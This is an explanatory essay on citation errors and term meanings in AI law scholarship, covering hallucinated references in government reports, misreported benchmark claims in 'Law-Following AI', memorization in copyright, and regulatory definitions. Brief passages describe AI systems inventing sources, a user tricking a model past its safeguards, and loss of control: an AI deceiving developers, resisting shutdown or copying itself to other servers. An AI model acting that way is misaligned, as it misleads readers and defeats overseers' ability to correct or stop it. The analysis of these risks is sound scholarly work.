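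The problem affected two reports from late 2025 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, grew suspicious of some vague passages, checked the footnote links and found that many didn't work. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* says the researchers found strong signs that an AI system had invented sources. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from a Stanford research centre, discusses all three cases and gives some of the counts below.

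| Document | Faulty references | Total | Share | Who found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House health report | 7 invented | 522 | 1.3% | Reporters |
| One ENISA report | 26 incorrect | 492 | 5.3% | University researchers |
| South African draft AI policy | At least 6 invented | 67 academic sources | 9.0% | Reporters |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the ENISA figure covers every incorrect footnote. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put the South African share slightly higher, at 10 percent or more. In each case, outsiders found the errors after publication by looking up the references. Student cite-checkers at law reviews do this before publication.

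Errors can arise when others cite a law review article. One online reading list on AI safety law gives *Law-Following AI* the right title and lead author, but it gets the other three authors' first names wrong and adds a fifth person who didn't write it. It also links to the wrong paper number on SSRN, so a legislator's assistant who followed the link would not find the article. The correct number is 5242643, as The ALI Adviser's page on O'Keefe and colleagues shows.

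### What cite-checkers catch

Editors at the *Fordham Law Review* confirmed that the sources for *Law-Following AI* existed and also preserved many of them. The footnotes give archived copies of most of the web pages that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, and the journal kept its own copies of many others. These copies are useful because AI companies often revise their technical documents and policies. For example, a reader can still see the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, although OpenAI has since rewritten them.

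Checking whether a source supports a sentence takes more work. The White House report also misdescribed real studies. Fortune (2025) quotes a researcher whose review compared antidepressants with one another and with a placebo, but did not include psychotherapy. Another researcher, Mariana Figueiro, said her study of screen time and sleep was about college students, not children, and appeared in a different journal from the one cited. A cite-checker who read the two abstracts would probably have noticed both mistakes.

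Cite-checkers usually check whether a sentence matches its source, not whether the source's evidence is any good. For *The Rules of Inference* (2002), the political scientists Lee Epstein and Gary King read more than 200 law review articles published between 1990 and 2000 with the word "empirical" in their titles. They concluded that every one broke at least one basic rule for drawing conclusions from evidence. For example, authors ignored other explanations for their findings or didn't say how they had chosen their cases. Epstein and King recommended better training, more expert review and public data archives.

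Several law professors replied in the same journal. Frank Cross, Michael Heise and Gregory Sisk agreed with much of the criticism but thought the standards were too rigid for real research to meet. Jack Goldsmith and Adrian Vermeule argued that legal scholars often have different aims from social scientists, such as interpreting doctrine or arguing for a reform. Richard Revesz defended his own study against Epstein and King's criticism. Epstein and King answered that anyone who makes a claim about the world has to follow the rules of inference, whatever the claim's purpose.

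For AI safety, Epstein and King have the better argument on that last point. A law professor who proposes a licensing agency because models can deceive their developers is making a legal and political judgment that rests on a factual claim. Their survey is weaker evidence of how often AI safety articles go wrong, because it covered legal scholars' own empirical research. AI safety articles mostly report other people's results, so their errors are more likely to be in the reporting.

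### Three claims in *Law-Following AI*

O'Keefe and colleagues need to show that AI systems are learning to reason about the law in order to argue that AI agents should obey it. On two pages they make three claims that readers can compare with the cited papers.

Some legal scholars write that OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than most people who take the bar exam, the test for new American lawyers. They cite *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, in which Martínez criticizes the widely repeated estimate that GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile. That estimate relied on February exams, which many people take after failing in July, and those repeat takers tend to score lower. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

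The claim therefore matches its source and is more modest than the original estimate. But it leaves out that GPT-4 did no better than a typical new lawyer, and much worse on the essays, where candidates have to explain their reasoning.

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) built *LegalBench*, a set of 162 legal tasks covering six types of reasoning, and tested 20 models on it. O'Keefe and colleagues correctly report that GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time and gave a sound analysis 79.7 percent of the time. But they mistakenly say the benchmark has six tasks rather than 162.

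They also write that "LLMs" recalled legal rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. That was GPT-4's score, the highest of the 20 models tested. The lowest was 14.0 percent, and the average was 32.6 percent. Most of the models were small and open, so the average understates what the best companies could do in 2023, but readers should still be told that 59.2 percent was the top score. A cite-checker could have caught both mistakes, since the number of tasks is in the abstract and the scores are in a table.

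The remaining claim is that AI systems are getting better at finding legal sources. A footnote cites *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) as using retrieval-augmented generation to make legal analysis more reliable. In this technique, software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Magesh and colleagues tested existing products rather than building such a system. They put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had promised to avoid or eliminate invented answers.

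The products did better than GPT-4 but still gave false information, or misstated what a source said, in 17 to 33 percent of their answers. The most accurate product answered 65 percent of the questions correctly. The paper supports the claim of progress, but the footnote omits its main finding, that the companies had oversold their products. The footnote dates the preprint to 30 May 2024, but a version dated 3 June added results for another Thomson Reuters product, which gave false answers nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

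Of the three claims, one is accurate but flattering, one is partly wrong and one omits its source's main finding. Most of the differences help the article's argument by making AI systems look better at law than the sources do. Correcting them wouldn't undermine the argument, because O'Keefe and colleagues say that models were not yet good enough and rely on the trend. They also mention invented cases and a study in which models struggled to follow simple rules. Three claims from one article are too few to estimate an error rate for law reviews, but they show that cite-checkers at a good journal can miss mistakes in technical material they were able to check.

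### Errors in technical papers

Technical papers have similar faults, and their reviewers are sometimes worse at catching invented sources. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) reports that dozens of papers accepted at NeurIPS cited publications that did not exist. Conference reviewers are not expected to look up every reference.

Hallucinated citations also appear across the sciences. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report a *Nature* analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of 2025 publications might contain invalid AI-generated references. In one case, a dental journal cited a paper attributed to Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated research. He didn't recognise the reference, although its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

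Technical researchers can also claim too much. In June 2023, MIT researchers posted a preprint about students without scientific training who spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the students could have found much of the information elsewhere, and showed in an appendix that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. The comparison covers only 2023 chatbots, so it is weak evidence about 2026 models. But the criticism of the preprint was fair, and it appeared in a student-edited law review, in an article by lawyers and computer scientists.

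A technical weakness in the same article is its statement that models like GPT-4 have trillions of parameters, which cites a news story about OpenAI's history. Neel Guha, its joint lead author, had also led the work on *LegalBench*, where he and his co-authors wrote more cautiously that such models were believed to have hundreds of billions of parameters and that exact details were unknown. The two papers share some authors, so ignorance of the technology can't explain the difference. Computer science readers might have challenged the firmer statement, whereas a law review's cite-checker only had to confirm that the news story supported it.

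### What "memorization" means in court

Lawyers and engineers can also use the same word for different things without either side being factually wrong. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) examines "memorization", a term central to the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper gave GPT-4 the opening of some of its articles, and the model continued them almost word for word. OpenAI replied that this was misuse and that its models did not normally behave this way.

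On OpenAI's account, any copying happens when a user writes an unusual prompt, so the user is largely to blame. Cooper and Grimmelmann think this mistakes the symptom for the cause. They define four terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Memorization | Someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a particular training text or image |
| Regurgitation | The model produces such a copy, whatever the user intended |
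| Extraction | A user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy |
| Reconstruction | Someone obtains such a copy by any method, including examining the model directly |

Memorization in this sense happens during training. If a model can reproduce an article, the article is already in the model, even if filters stop users from seeing it. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that the model itself is a "copy" of the article under copyright law, much as a disc is a copy of the film it stores. They don't say whether making such a copy is illegal, since that depends on other rules, including fair use.

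The technical definition of memorization is narrower than it may sound to a judge. When a user asked an image generator for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in an English town, it produced a recognisable Darth Vader. This isn't memorization, because no such picture existed for the model to copy, though it may still raise a copyright problem. A court also can't adopt an engineer's numerical test for copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite one case in which "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe copyright and another in which a longer advertising phrase was not protected.

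A similar dispute could easily arise over dangerous capabilities. If a model explains how to make a virus only after a user tricks it into ignoring its safeguards, the developer could blame the user. A regulator could answer that the knowledge was in the model all along and that the developer could have trained it differently.

### Alignment, loss of control and critical risk

"Alignment" has even more meanings. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish between aligning an AI agent with its user's intentions, with moral values that the developer usually chooses, and with the law. In the last two cases, the agent still serves its user, but only within limits.

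| Request | Aligned with the user's intent | Aligned with the developer's values | Aligned with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete emails that a court has ordered a company to keep | Deletes them | Depends on the values | Refuses |
| Write a crude but lawful joke | Writes it | May refuse | Writes it |

A statute that required developers to test models for "alignment" would have to specify what the models should be aligned with. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* partly deals with this by separating the normative problem of choosing the standard from the technical problem of making a system meet it.

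Authors also disagree about whether "alignment" describes a model or the whole system around it. O'Keefe and colleagues use the word for every technique that steers an AI system's behaviour. They note that others limit it to the model's own tendencies. In that narrower sense, a misaligned model could be part of a fairly safe system if other software blocked its harmful actions. So two developers could report truthfully on alignment to the same regulator and describe different things. Guha and colleagues also apply the word to regulation, which they call misaligned when it doesn't fit the harm or when its goals conflict.

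"Loss of control" changes meaning between technical and legal texts. In the technical literature that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, the worry is that an AI system might deceive its developers, gather resources and resist attempts to correct it or shut it down. The EU's Code of Practice uses the term in much the same way, for humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, and requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. An engineer would call it a clear loss of control if an agent copied itself to another company's servers and ignored every order to stop. If nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report it under that part of the California law, but might have to under another part.

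The meaning of "critical" has shifted too. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, "Critical" was the higher of two levels of dangerous capability, so a model could reach it before harming anyone. In California's vetoed SB 1047, a "critical harm" was an actual disaster, with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. One kind involved a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. An early version of New York's RAISE Act used the same idea, and an Illinois bill defined "critical risk" in a similar way, as O'Keefe and colleagues note. They correctly describe these bills as covering models that cause human injury by behaving criminally, but leave out how large the harm would have to be.

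None of these definitions is wrong. Legislators often need narrower terms than researchers do, because a company can be fined only under a rule clear enough to follow. But an official may read a technical paper's estimate of how often models reach a "critical" level and mistake it for the chance of a disaster.

### Can anyone carry out the proposals?

A proposal can describe the technology accurately and still require something that nobody knows how to do. Guha and colleagues write in a law review article that computer scientists propose solutions that may be illegal and that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. They examine four popular proposals and find problems with each.

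| Proposal | What it requires | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish information about AI | Some information is impossible to collect, and agencies need experts to check the rest |
| Registration | Developers give information to the government | The criteria may not match the risk, and companies may find ways to avoid them |
| Licensing | Developers need permission to operate | It is hard to set one standard for systems with many uses, and licences may protect large companies from competition |
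| Auditing | Auditors examine a system or company | There are few agreed tests, auditors may not be independent, and audits are expensive |

Disclosure can be difficult even though it looks like the easiest of the four, because companies may not have the information a regulator orders them to publish. Federal guidelines for assessing algorithms, for example, call for developers to outline a project's possible impacts, which they may be unable to predict. Rules that require an explanation of each output face another obstacle, because researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of an explanation.

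The accuracy of disclosures is also a problem. Some scholars argue that disclosure works fairly well in financial markets because shareholders can sue over false statements and professional analysts explain complicated reports to others. Members of the public who read an AI company's safety report have much less help. A regulator that wants to verify the report needs inspectors or whistleblowers, which makes disclosure more expensive.

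*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief based on the same work, warned that hurried regulation could distract, fail or backfire. It advised policymakers to improve the government's understanding of AI's risks before adopting rules that might be impossible to follow. This advice is easier to reconcile with disclosure and registration than with licensing, because officials can't learn much about private systems unless companies share information.

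Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* contains a good counterargument. It holds that requirements to test AI systems give developers a reason to create the missing testing methods. On this view, waiting until the methods exist could mean waiting indefinitely. The argument is strongest for problems that money and effort can probably solve, such as developing better tests, and weaker for impacts that nobody can foresee.

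The state laws are another partial answer. A company can publish and follow its own safety plan, as SB 53 requires, without predicting every effect of its model, though somebody still has to check what it publishes. The yearly audits in Illinois will show whether outside auditors can do that. Guha and colleagues also left politics out of their analysis and acknowledged that lawmakers may have to accept an imperfect but useful scheme. Some of them, including Cuéllar and Bommasani, also worked on the California report, so they, at least, were willing to recommend rules despite these difficulties.

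### How quickly a correct claim expires

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if an article takes 18 months to go from finished draft to print, time horizons double five times in between, a 32-fold increase. If an author correctly wrote that models could manage one-hour tasks, the article would appear when models could manage 32-hour tasks.

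METR's other figures suggest a somewhat smaller change. Time horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, which means one doubling every 4.2 months, or about a 19-fold increase in 18 months. The later figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so neither calculation is exact. METR also used mainly software tasks, and a model that can work on tasks 32 times as long isn't necessarily 32 times as dangerous. But even a 19-fold change could make a proposal's description of AI agents badly misleading.

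*Law-Following AI* had a much shorter delay before publication. In March 2025, when some of its sources were last checked, it described AI agents as "brittle and unreliable" and mainly a research project. It was announced as a working paper that May, with publication due in the autumn. At METR's later rate, time horizons would have slightly more than doubled between May and September. Officials who read the working paper avoided that delay, but their version might not have been fully cite-checked.

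Other articles took longer. Guha and colleagues published their policy brief 13 months before the law review article appeared. Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their essay in April 2024, and it was still awaiting publication when they revised it in March 2025. They used the time to add newer research, and their definition of memorization doesn't depend on which model is currently best.

Claims about what models can do age much faster. O'Keefe and colleagues cited an earlier paper in which the best model solved 1.9 percent of the problems on a programming test, and reported that by March 2025 the leading system solved 64.6 percent on a revised version. They also noted that GPT-4 was already two years old. Their case rests on this rapid improvement, so it has aged better than the individual test scores in their footnotes.
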